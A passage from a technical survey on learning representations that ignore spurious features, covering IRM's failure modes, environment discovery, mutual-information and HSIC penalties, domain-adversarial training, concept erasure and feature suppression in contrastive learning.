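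Sampling error in real training sets can also make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the invariant predictor and changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, about as much as sampling error might. After that change, the only predictor that satisfied the constraint exactly was one that output zero for every input. IRMv1 tolerates such errors when λ is moderate, but beyond some value of λ it abruptly collapses to the same zero output. Yet in the linear example of the previous section, removing the proxy completely required λ to grow without limit. In theory, λ can grow with the sample size, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to set it.

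They also found a case in which two predictors are invariant under the exact form of IRM with unlimited data. One uses a feature that is equally informative in every environment. The other uses a feature that is more informative than the first in the training environments but almost useless in some new ones. IRM selects the second because its constraint applies to what a feature's values imply about the label, not to how often the informative values occur.

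### Environments that barely differ

The number of environments matters less if they are all alike. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the difference with a separation parameter γ. Let m(e, j, x) be the average value of proxy j in environment e among inputs whose intended features equal x. Then

γ² = the average over x of max_j [ max_e m(e, j, x) − min_e m(e, j, x) ]².

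Roughly speaking, γ is the largest gap between two environments in the average value of any proxy, once the intended features are held fixed.

In their main model, each proxy is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the environments differ only in those multiples. If γ is zero, the multiples are the same in every environment, so the data distribution is too. Comparing environments then can't rule out any representation, even with unlimited data.

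When γ is small but not zero, the difference is there but hard to see. The random error in an average of n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To reveal a gap of size γ, that error has to be smaller than γ, so n has to be larger than about 1/γ². Zhou and colleagues proved a version of this for the whole problem. The number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

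where d is the total number of feature dimensions, k is the number of intended ones and |E| is the number of environments. Well below this number, every method fails badly on some problem of this kind. Cutting γ from 0.4 to 0.1 multiplies the requirement by 16, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones.

γ measures only the largest gap, so the 1/γ² rule holds only if the environments also differ in every other direction in which the proxies can vary. That takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same threshold as in Rosenfeld and colleagues. With fewer, recovery may still be possible if the proxies vary in some simple pattern.

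Raising γ from 0 to 0.8 on Colored MNIST increased IRM's accuracy on the worst group from 61% to 84%. ERM's rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%. So varied environments help even when the objective ignores which environment each example came from.

Similar environments are a bigger problem when the network is large. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that if the total training loss is at most δ, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. This is because the loss cannot fall below zero, so a smooth loss that is close to zero cannot have a steep slope. A network that classifies cows by background and memorizes the exceptions therefore has a small penalty too. The penalty may also take effect too late. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) shows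 that in a small two-layer model the penalty is fourth-order in the weights, so it is negligible while the weights are small.

Yoshida and Slavakis propose two penalties that amplify the differences between environments. Both square each example's gradient before averaging, rather than after. One then adds the variance of the result across environments. The other gives extra weight to the environment with the largest value and can give the rest negative weight, which imitates a more extreme environment than any in the data. In a linear test with two fairly similar environments, the second penalty reduced the error in the intended features' weights from 0.80 to 0.22. With even more similar environments, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01.

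The gains on images were smaller. The variance version raised IRMv1's accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1% on Colored MNIST. On PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, it raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 75.9%, still below ERM's 76.7%. If γ is zero, there is no difference to exaggerate. Another drawback is that the new penalty is no longer zero for the invariant predictor when labels are noisy. In the three-equation example, predicting from X₁ alone has an IRMv1 penalty of zero but a new penalty of 4e⁴.

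It is hard to tell which of the many later versions of IRM is best. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared seven on Colored MNIST. When each training step used the whole data set, as in most earlier work, accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 67.9%. With smaller batches, all seven scored between 67.7% and 68.8%, so much of the apparent difference between methods came from the batch size. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a single test environment can make a model look more invariant than it is, and they recommend testing on a range of environments. Their own method, BLOC-IRM, solves the two-level problem more directly and beat the other methods in nearly all their experiments. But in Yoshida and Slavakis's comparison, it averaged 64.2% across four image data sets, against 68.2% for IRMv1.

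### Building environments from the data

If the recorded environments are too similar, or nobody recorded any, an algorithm can try to divide the data more usefully. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) train two networks, each on a random half of the training data, and each network also predicts labels for the other half. When one of these predictions is confidently wrong, the algorithm often replaces the example's label with the wrong answer, and the other network trains on the new label. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time.

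The relabelling is meant to make the two networks increase each other's reliance on the proxy. A network that relies on the background tends to misclassify a cow on a beach, and relabelling the cow "camel" makes the background rule fit even better. At the end, every example that either network misclassifies under its original label goes into one environment, and the rest go into a second. The proxy tends to disagree with the label in the first environment and agrees with it in the second, which is about as large a difference as the data allow.

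Pezeshki and colleagues then used these environments to minimize the loss on the worst group. Across four standard benchmarks, worst-group accuracy averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.6% with human-labelled groups and about 67% without group labels. Unlike most earlier discovery methods, XRM does not need a validation set with human labels to decide when to stop training.

XRM still assumes that the proxy is easier to learn than the intended feature. To show what happens when it isn't, Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on Lin and colleagues' two coloured-digit problems, which look identical once the environments are pooled. On new data, XRM did better than ERM when shape was the stable feature (71% against 37%) but worse when colour was (57% against 85%).

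### Identifiable but hard to find

Even with enough data and varied environments, finding the invariant features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems in which only one weighted combination of the inputs predicts the label equally well in every environment. An exhaustive search can find this combination from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But under a certain assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find it, even approximately, from that many examples.

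Zhou and colleagues call their assumption a "samplable supervised sparse recovery primitive". They assume there is a problem in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few inputs, a fast procedure can generate examples, and no fast algorithm can recover the combination from them. The idea comes from the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a group of mutually connected points in a random network. No known fast algorithm can find the group when it is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network. But they do not derive their assumption from the hardness of planted clique, and they point out that some simple versions of the recovery problem are easy.

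The proof turns the hard problem into one about invariance by adding a single proxy whose link to the label differs between environments. That proxy is easy to spot. All the difficulty is in finding the combination that predicts the label, which would be just as hard with one environment and no proxy. The theorem therefore shows that comparing environments does not make a hard search easy, but it gives little reason to think that computational difficulty is why IRM fails on photographs.

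In small experiments with 20 features, four of them intended, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. But exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of features grows. There are 4,845 ways to choose four features from 20, but about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 from 100. Fast methods can succeed when the proxies are easy to identify, for example when their correlations with the label clearly change between environments while those of the intended features stay the same. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring these correlations in an ordinarily trained network's representation before concluding that the algorithm is at fault. If the correlations hardly change between environments, collecting data from more varied environments will usually help more than collecting more examples from the same ones.

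## Does penalizing information about a nuisance remove reliance on it?

Invariant risk minimization and its relatives test whether a representation's link to the label is stable. Another family of objectives tries to keep the nuisance out of the representation, so that the classifier has nothing to rely on. Such an objective needs a measure of how much the representation reveals about the nuisance. The usual choice is *mutual information*, which for two variables U and V is

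I(U;V) = the average of log₂ [ p(u,v) / (p(u) · p(v)) ].

The fraction compares how often two values occur together to how often they would if U and V were independent. The average is in bits, and it is zero only when U and V are independent. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) lists two further properties: processing V cannot increase I(U;V), and recoding V reversibly leaves it unchanged. So if φ(X) carries no information about the nuisance, neither does any prediction computed from φ(X).

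### Hiding the environment, overall or within each class

Researchers add one of two penalties to the ordinary loss, weighted by a constant λ. The first, I(φ(X);E), is zero when the representation φ(X) has the same overall distribution in every environment E. The second, the conditional penalty I(φ(X);E | Y), is zero when, within each class Y, φ(X) has the same distribution in every environment. If the data include a label Z for the nuisance itself, Z can replace E.

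The choice matters even in the cow problem. Suppose archives A and B are the same size, cows make up 80% of A and 20% of B, and the usual background appears in 95% of A and 60% of B.

| What φ(X) contains | Information about the archive | Information about the archive within each class |
|---|---|---|
| Animal shape | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Background | 0.08 bits | 0.09 bits |

The unconditional penalty falls mainly on shape, the intended feature, while the conditional penalty falls only on the background.

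### Turning the penalty into a training signal

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a neural network, so each method uses a substitute. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the best-known one. It was designed for *domain adaptation*, in which engineers have labelled data from one environment, the source, and unlabelled data from another, the target. Each training step works like this:

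1. An encoder turns each input into a representation φ(X).
2. A label predictor guesses Y from φ(X) for the labelled examples.
3. An environment classifier guesses E from φ(X) for all examples.
4. The label predictor and the environment classifier each adjust their parameters to reduce their own loss.
5. The encoder follows the label predictor's gradient as usual, but it receives the environment classifier's gradient with the sign reversed and multiplied by λ. It therefore changes in a way that helps the label predictor and hinders the environment classifier.

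One extra layer between the encoder and the environment classifier reverses the gradients. It passes values forward unchanged and multiplies gradients by −1 during backpropagation.

If the environment classifier's loss is cross-entropy, it gives a lower bound on the mutual information between φ(X) and E. The lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about E that remains once φ(X) is known. With two equally common environments, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, so a loss of 0.7 bits means φ(X) contains at least 0.3 bits about E. It may contain more, since a better classifier might exist. Adversarial training therefore lowers this bound, which does not guarantee that the information itself falls.

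The *variational information bottleneck* uses an upper bound instead. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) aim to maximize I(φ(X);Y) − β · I(φ(X);X), which penalizes all information the representation retains about the input. Their encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the label predictor receives a random draw from it. The loss is the prediction error plus β times the divergence between that Gaussian and a fixed reference distribution. On average, this divergence is at least as large as I(φ(X);X).

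On handwritten digits, a β of 0.001 reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. When β exceeded about 0.01, the representation held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart, and the error rate rose sharply. But the bottleneck doesn't distinguish nuisances from other properties. It tends to drop a watermark unrelated to the label, because encoding it uses bits without improving prediction. It can keep a background that improves prediction in training, unless the intended feature already determines the label, as in the problem that Ahuja and colleagues studied.

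Kernel measures of dependence need no adversary. To see what they add to ordinary correlation, suppose a one-number representation is +1 or −1 with equal probability in archive A and always 0 in archive B. Its average is zero in both, so it has no correlation with the archive, yet its square identifies the archive every time. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) checks a large set of such nonlinear functions at once. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, give the standard estimate from n examples:

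HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K lists how similar each pair of representations is, L does the same for the nuisance values, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is large when examples with similar representations also have similar nuisance values. With a suitable kernel (the function that scores similarity) and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the nuisance are independent.

### Why hiding the environment can force errors

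Suppose 50% of cases are positive at hospital A and 90% at hospital B, and φ(X) has exactly the same distribution at both. A classifier that uses only φ(X) must then predict "positive" at the same rate r at both hospitals. Each error changes the number of positive predictions by only one, so the error rate at each hospital is at least the gap between r and the rate of positive cases there. This gap is |0.5 − r| at A and |0.9 − r| at B. The two gaps sum to at least 0.4 for any r, so a classifier that makes no errors at A must be wrong on at least 40% of cases at B.

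Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general bound of this kind. Let d_Y be the distance between the label distributions in the two environments, and d_φ the distance between the representation distributions, both on a scale from 0 to 1 called the Jensen–Shannon distance. If d_Y is at least d_φ, the two error rates sum to at least

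½ · (d_Y − d_φ)².

For the two hospitals, this formula guarantees a total error of at least 0.07, a much weaker bound than the counting argument gives. But it shows how the unavoidable error shrinks when a method leaves some difference between the environments. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms of this type are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

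Equal label rates do not make alignment safe either. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, inputs in environment A are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Inputs in environment B are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every input correctly. If the encoder adds 1 to inputs from A and subtracts 1 from inputs from B, the representations in both environments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the positives are the upper half in A and the lower half in B. Any classifier of these representations is wrong about each point in exactly one environment, so its error rates in the two environments sum to 1.

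This matters because a domain adaptation theorem had made alignment look safe. The theorem bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, the difference between the two input distributions, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve across both environments. In the example, alignment reduces the second term to zero but raises the third from 0 to 1. Labels from B would reveal the problem during training, but they are unavailable in domain adaptation.

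Zhao and colleagues also ran adversarial training on pairs of digit datasets in which some digits are more common than others. Accuracy on the target dataset rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source dataset kept improving. We would expect this decline from the bound, although other effects of prolonged adversarial training could produce a similar curve.

### What the conditional penalty assumes

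Penalizing information about the environment only within each class avoids the bound. A perfect test for the disease comes back positive for 50% of patients at hospital A and 90% at hospital B, so its result carries information about the hospital. But the result is always positive for patients with the disease and always negative for the rest, so within each class it carries no such information. The test therefore has zero conditional penalty and zero error.

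Imposing both penalties in full would be worse than imposing either alone. Suppose φ(X) has distribution p₁ among positive cases and p₀ among negative ones at both hospitals, as the conditional penalty requires. Its overall distribution is then 0.5p₁ + 0.5p₀ at A and 0.9p₁ + 0.1p₀ at B. The other penalty requires these to be equal, which is possible only if p₁ = p₀, so φ(X) is independent of the label.

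The conditional penalty needs labels from every environment. Domain adaptation methods often use a model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, in place of missing labels. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that when target data are scarce, pseudo-labels may be noisy and estimates of alignment may be unreliable.

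The penalty also assumes that the intended feature has the same distribution within a class wherever the data come from. This is plausible when the label causes the input, as when a disease produces the pattern in a scan, but it can fail when the input causes the label. Suppose age raises the risk of a disease equally at hospitals A and B, but B admits older patients. The sick patients at B are then older than those at A, so the penalty discourages the model from using age. Invariant risk minimization would allow the model to use age, because the risk at any age is the same in both hospitals.

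If the two environments have the same bias, the conditional penalty misses it, just as IRM does. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) point out that a representation that includes only some causes of the label can also pass tests of invariance in the training environments, then fail when the omitted causes shift. Their method trains a second representation to hold environment-specific information and uses HSIC within each class to keep the two independent. They prove that this condition, combined with an IRM-type constraint, recovers all the causal features under their assumptions about how the data were generated.

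### Counterfactual invariance and the choice of penalty

Recording the nuisance Z avoids the problem of a shared bias, because we can measure how Z relates to the model's output even in a single environment. We still have to choose between the two penalties, and Veitch and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. They start from the fact that a counterfactually invariant predictor depends only on the parts of the input that the nuisance does not affect.

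When the label causes the input, as with film ratings, the parts of the input that genre doesn't affect still reflect the rating. Ratings may differ between genres, so a counterfactually invariant prediction can be correlated with genre overall. This correlation disappears among films with the same rating, so the right penalty is the one conditioned on the rating.

When the input causes the label, as with "helpful" votes, holding the label fixed can create a correlation. An uninformative review with many votes probably got them for some other reason, such as a generous audience, and generous audiences may be more common for cheerful reviews. Among reviews with the same number of votes, informativeness and sentiment are then related, even if they are unrelated overall. The unconditional penalty is right in this case. But if the nuisance and the label are linked only by how the data were selected,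 with no common cause, the conditional penalty is right again.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a language model that they trained to classify text. The penalties measured the distance between the distributions of the model's outputs at different values of Z. In one test, the label was a product's review score, and the researchers altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a random binary nuisance. The conditional penalty matches the causal structure of this test. Changing the nuisance altered 1.4% of predicted labels under that penalty and 2.8% under the best version of the unconditional one.

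In a more natural test, the model predicted whether a product belonged to the "Clothing" category, and sentiment was the nuisance. The category shapes the text, so the unconditional penalty is the wrong one, and it made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. A second test used a benchmark about whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words are the proxy. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, but the unconditional penalty did not improve it. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same answer, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to zero.

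Fawkes showed that even the right penalty at exactly zero does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose cows and camels face left or right equally often, whatever the background. A model could answer "cow" for animals that face left on grass or right on sand, and "camel" otherwise. It would answer "cow" half the time on each background, within each class and overall, so its answers would contain no information about the background. Yet replacing the background would reverse its answer on every photograph. This rule is useless for telling cows from camels, but a model could use shape for clear photographs and this rule for blurred ones without raising the penalty. This is possible because a penalty on mutual information compares distributions of answers and does not measure whether the answer for a single photograph would change if its background did.

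Counterfactual invariance can also rule out useful features. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. Detail then causes helpfulness votes, but because sentiment affects detail, a counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore it even if it is useful in every environment.

### How would anyone know that the information is gone?

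If even one classifier can predict a nuisance from a representation, the representation contains information about it, but showing that the information is absent requires ruling out every possible classifier.

An environment classifier's failure during adversarial training is weak evidence that the encoder has removed information about the environment. Suppose the classifier correctly predicts "archive A" whenever a certain number in φ(X) is positive. The encoder can make these predictions wrong by reversing the number's sign, but φ(X) still contains as much information as before because the change is reversible. The classifier can adapt, but the encoder may then change again. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) warn in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that a classifier trained afterwards may still recover an attribute that adversarial training seemed to remove. A better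 check is to freeze the encoder and train several new classifiers of different kinds, though a kind that wasn't tried might still recover the attribute.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate directly. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proved that, without assumptions about the data, no high-confidence lower bound on it can grow faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. Certifying 20 bits therefore takes on the order of a million examples. This limit affects InfoNCE, a bound used in contrastive learning, more than it affects nuisance penalties, because knowing which of two environments an example came from provides at most one bit. The difficulty for nuisance penalties is that a high-dimensional representation can encode that bit in many ways.

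Foresti and colleagues tested estimators on data with known mutual information and found no universal winner. Some results are troubling for anyone who wants to use an estimate as a penalty:

- On raw images of handwritten digits with a true value of 5 nats (about 7 bits), a neural estimator called MINE was off by 2.3 nats.
- On colour photographs compressed to 16 numbers each, MINE was off by at most 0.02 nats, but neural estimators failed completely on the uncompressed versions.
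- On the same compressed photographs, an estimator called WKL had an error equal to the true value at every level tested, which is the score of a method that always reports zero.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that neural estimators become reliable when the dependence lies in a few hidden dimensions, the network is flexible enough to capture it, and the data set is large enough. These conditions are hard to verify while training is still changing the representation. Kernel measures have a similar weakness, since *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that kernel tests are sensitive to the choice of kernel and its width.

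Conditioning on the label makes measurement harder still. A batch of 64 images with ten classes and two environments has about three images for each combination. If the label is continuous, such as a patient's age, most values occur only once. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two variables, A and B, are each the thirtieth decimal digit of a random number C plus separate noise. A and B look strongly dependent and C looks irrelevant, although C accounts for the whole relationship. Shah and Peters had earlier proved that every test of conditional independence given a continuous variable fails in some cases like this one. A test that keeps false alarms below 5% in all such cases detects real dependence no more than 5% of the time.

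In practice, methods assume that relationships vary smoothly with the label. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka et al., 2022) uses this assumption to do most of the estimation before training. Its method, CIRCE, first learns from separate data how the nuisance depends on the label. During training, it penalizes only dependence between φ(X) and the part of the nuisance that the label does not predict, which is much easier to estimate from a small batch.

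Another way to simplify the problem is to penalize only the model's output, as Veitch and colleagues do. A single probability can encode far less about a nuisance than a representation with hundreds of dimensions can. The representation may still contain information about the background, but this is harmless if the final classifier ignores it.

### Erasing a concept after training

*Concept erasure* also tries to remove information about a nuisance, but after the model has been trained. For example, researchers modify a language model's representations of short biographies to remove the person's gender while keeping other information, such as their profession.

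Linear methods remove directions in the representation that are associated with the attribute. One of them, LEACE, uses an exact formula to make the average representation the same for every value of the attribute. No linear classifier can then predict the attribute with a lower cross-entropy loss than one that ignores the representation. This proven guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier example, where values are ±1 in archive A and 0 in archive B, the averages already match, so LEACE would change nothing, and squaring the values would still reveal the archive. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could also use information about the attribute that a linear method leaves behind.

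*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes nonlinear erasure as "largely an open problem". Akbari and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover attributes after earlier nonlinear methods, including ones that retrained the language model. Some of those methods apply linear erasure in a richer feature space, which protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to reduce HSIC with the attribute while preserving HSIC with the task label and the original representation. It then rearranges the result to make the task information more accessible, and repeats both steps. In all their experiments, Obliviator kept more task accuracy than earlier methods at each level of erasure. Erasure reduced task accuracy less for representations from more capable language models, which separate the attribute from other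 information better.

Simai and colleagues instead train an encoder that outputs Z (here the erased representation) and a decoder that receives both Z and the attribute C. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing the original representation X, plus a multiple of HSIC(Z,C). If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then Z contains everything in X except what C supplies. This follows because independence gives H(Z) = H(Z | C), where H is entropy, and X and Z determine each other once C is known, so H(Z | C) = H(X | C). In predicting professions from biographies, this method kept more accuracy than Obliviator for the same amount of leaked gender information, even though it used no profession labels.

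The proof describes an ideal that training only approximates. It also assumes that everything else in X is independent of the attribute. In a simulation, small violations of that assumption did little damage, but many real attributes are correlated with the task. Suppose 10% of the women and 2% of the men in a data set are nurses. Once gender is completely erased, any classifier must label the same share of women and men as nurses, so its error rates for the two groups sum to at least 8%. A better erasure method cannot remove this bound, which is the same one as in the example of the two hospitals.

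## Which features does contrastive learning keep and which does it drop?

Most penalties and erasure methods need a recorded value of the nuisance for each example. *Contrastive learning* uses pairs of inputs instead. It trains an encoder to give the two members of a *positive pair* similar representations and to give unrelated inputs different ones. Engineers usually make the pairs without labels, by altering one photograph in two ways, such as cropping it and shifting its colours. These alterations are called *augmentations*.

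### The InfoNCE loss

The most common contrastive loss is InfoNCE. Each training step works like this:

1. Take an input, the anchor, and a second input that forms a positive pair with it.
2. Take m other inputs, the *negatives*, usually from the rest of the batch.
3. Encode each input as a vector of length 1, and compute the anchor's similarity to the positive, s⁺, and to the negatives, s₁ to s_m. Each similarity is between −1 and 1.
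4. Adjust the encoder to lower the loss

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_m/τ) ) ].

This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that picks the positive from m + 1 candidates. With 255 negatives, an encoder that gives every input the same representation has a loss of log 256, or about 5.5 nats.

The *temperature* τ controls how much the most similar negatives count. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun et al., 2021) shows that the loss pushes each negative away from the anchor with a force proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity between the two. A negative with similarity 0.8 gets about 5 times the push of one with similarity 0 when τ is 0.5, and about 3,000 times when τ is 0.1.

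### Pairs as a statement of invariance

The choice of pairs determines which differences the encoder is trained to ignore. If each pair shows the same animal in different colours, encoding colour lowers s⁺, so the loss favours dropping colour. Encoding a property that both members share doesn't lower s⁺ and helps distinguish the positive from the negatives, so the encoder may keep it.

| Positive pair | What differs | What both share |
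|---|---|---|
| Two crops of one photograph | Position, scale | Animal, colours, most of the background |
| The same crops with distorted colours | Position, scale, colour | Animal, background texture |
| One cow pasted onto grass and onto sand | Background | Animal |
| Photographs of two different cows | Markings, pose, lighting | Species, and usually the background |

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that this can work exactly as intended. They assume that a smooth, invertible process produces each image from hidden factors. *Content* is the group of factors that never change within a pair, and *style* is the group that may change. Their loss has two terms:

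average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x⁺)‖² − H(φ(x)).

The first term pulls the members of each pair together. The second rewards a high entropy H, which spreads the representations out. Any encoder that minimizes this loss provably outputs an invertible function of the content, so its representation contains everything about the content and nothing about the style. Dependence on any style factor would separate some pairs, and dropping part of the content would leave the outputs less spread out than they could be. This is an identifiability result, meaning that unlimited data would determine the content up to a reversible recoding.

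The theorem allows content and style to be correlated, so an animal's usual background can count as style as long as the pairs vary it and unusual combinations of animal and background sometimes occur. The other assumptions are stricter. Every style factor must change in some pairs, the representation must have exactly as many dimensions as the content, and training must reach the minimum of the loss with unlimited data.

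Content here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, which may include a proxy. If each pair is two crops of one photograph, the grass behind a cow is content too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found it hard to design image augmentations that leave a chosen factor unchanged. In their tests on rendered objects, the augmentations that gave good object classification changed all the other factors.

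InfoNCE is close to the loss in the theorem. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) rewrote InfoNCE as two terms, one that aligns pairs and one that spreads representations out. They found that several ways of spreading representations out worked about equally well on standard image benchmarks if the network had enough extra layers between the representation and the loss.

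### Why an encoder may drop a feature that both images share

An encoder can drop a feature even when both members of each pair share it. Robinson and colleagues call this *feature suppression*, and they proved that it can occur even when the InfoNCE loss is at its minimum. Their model has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. An encoder that outputs only one of these features gives both members of a pair the same output and spreads the outputs evenly, which minimizes the loss when there are unlimited negatives. So for any given feature, some optimal encoders keep it and others discard it. This is compatible with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, because here the output has too few dimensions to hold all the content.

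Suppose the loss compares each positive with 255 negatives, and every photograph has a small code in one corner. The code survives augmentation and takes one of k equally likely values. An encoder that reads only the code can't distinguish the positive from negatives with the same code. If n negatives share the positive's code, the loss is about log(1 + n) higher than for an encoder that can tell all the photographs apart. The average excess is at most log(1 + 255/k).

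| Number of possible codes | Average number of negatives with the same code | Excess loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.5 | 3.3 nats |
| 100 | 2.55 | 1.3 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.255 | 0.23 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000255 | 0.0003 nats |

The encoder can still reduce its loss a lot by also learning to recognize the animal when there are only ten codes. But with a million codes, learning everything else about the photograph would reduce the loss by less than 0.0003 nats, so training puts almost no pressure on the encoder to learn it.

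Chen and colleagues tested this by adding channels to real images that encoded a random integer, the same for both members of a pair. A few bits of this information suppressed the learning of other features, and could prevent it altogether. In images with several objects, a large object suppressed the learning of smaller ones. Colour has a similar effect in ordinary photographs. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them without recognizing any objects. Engineers therefore distort the colours at random, and representations are much worse without this step.

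Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, give a reason why training may not escape such a solution even when the output has room for more. An encoder with a short output has to leave something out. Padding the output of the best such encoder with zeros leaves every similarity, and therefore the loss, unchanged. They proved that the gradient at the padded encoder is zero, so training can get stuck there. The best achievable loss hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so a padded encoder can have nearly as low a loss as the best encoder with a much longer output.

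### When a lower loss makes a representation worse

Robinson and colleagues measured suppression on Trifeature, a set of artificial images in which colour, shape and texture each take ten values. They trained 33 encoders with different settings and tested how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from each encoder's representation. Encoders with lower InfoNCE loss gave lower error on colour but higher error on shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs of objects with handwritten digits pasted on top, those with lower loss were better at recognising the digits and worse at recognising the objects. Choosing between these encoders by loss would therefore tend to select one that was worse at recognising shapes or objects.

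Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning the Unlearned* that after training with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, a linear classifier predicted colour with 100% accuracy, texture with 92% and shape with 44%. In another test, each input combined a photograph with a handwritten digit in a separate channel. The classifier identified 99% of the digits but only 10% of the photographs, which is chance for ten classes. MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, did much better on both shape (85%) and photographs (77%).

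The size of the reward cannot be the only cause. Colour and texture together take only 100 values, so by the calculation above, an encoder with 255 negatives could still gain about a nat by learning more than those two features. SimCLR nevertheless did poorly on shape, which suggests that ease of learning also matters, as it does in ordinary training.

Making the negatives harder changes which features an encoder learns. Robinson and colleagues did this by lowering the temperature or by choosing negatives that resembled the anchor. The encoders learned more about shape and texture but less about colour. A related theorem explains this trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives have the same value of some feature, the feature cannot help identify the positive, and every optimal encoder discards it. Negatives can therefore specify an invariance too. For example, if every negative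 has the same background as the anchor, the background does not help the encoder identify the positive.

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep more features at once:

- **Implicit feature modification** (Robinson and colleagues) subtracts a small amount from s⁺ and adds it to every negative's similarity, which imitates examples that the current features distinguish less well. Training averages this loss with the ordinary one. It improved accuracy on all three Trifeature features at every temperature tested. On 100 classes of ordinary photographs, the gain was smaller, from 80.4% to 81.1%.
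- **Multistage contrastive learning** (Zhang, Lan and colleagues) trains one encoder, groups the images by their representations, and then trains another encoder with negatives from the anchor's own group. Features that the first encoder already uses are of little help there. The final representation joins the outputs of all the stages. Applied to CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, it raised average accuracy from 20.0% to 32.6% on a benchmark of visual differences that CLIP tends to miss, such as which way a rabbit is facing.
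- **Predicting the input** (Li and colleagues) adds a second loss for reconstructing the image, which becomes large if the representation has lost information.

All three can help when we don't know which features later tasks will need, but none of them specifies which features the encoder should discard. Training the encoder to predict the input even favors keeping nuisance features. A classifier trained on a representation that contains both shape and background can still rely on the background.

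### More information does not mean a better representation

One common justification for InfoNCE is that it maximizes mutual information. With K candidates and independently drawn negatives, log K minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the representations of the two members of a pair, so lowering the loss raises the bound. But the bound cannot exceed log K, which is 5.5 nats for 256 candidates. A corner code with a million values carries 13.8 nats, so an encoder that reads only the code can bring the bound almost to its maximum. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) found that the bounds available at the time all became badly biased or highly variable when the true information was large.

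Even measuring mutual information exactly would not solve the problem. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) treated the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits as positive pairs. Their encoders were invertible for any parameters, so they lost no information and mutual information stayed at its maximum throughout training. A linear classifier's accuracy on the representation still improved. The researchers then trained the same type of encoder to make linear classification as hard as possible. This encoder also had maximum mutual information, but a linear classifier did worse on its output than on raw pixels. Similarly, a compressed image file preserves every pixel, but a linear classifier can hardly use it.

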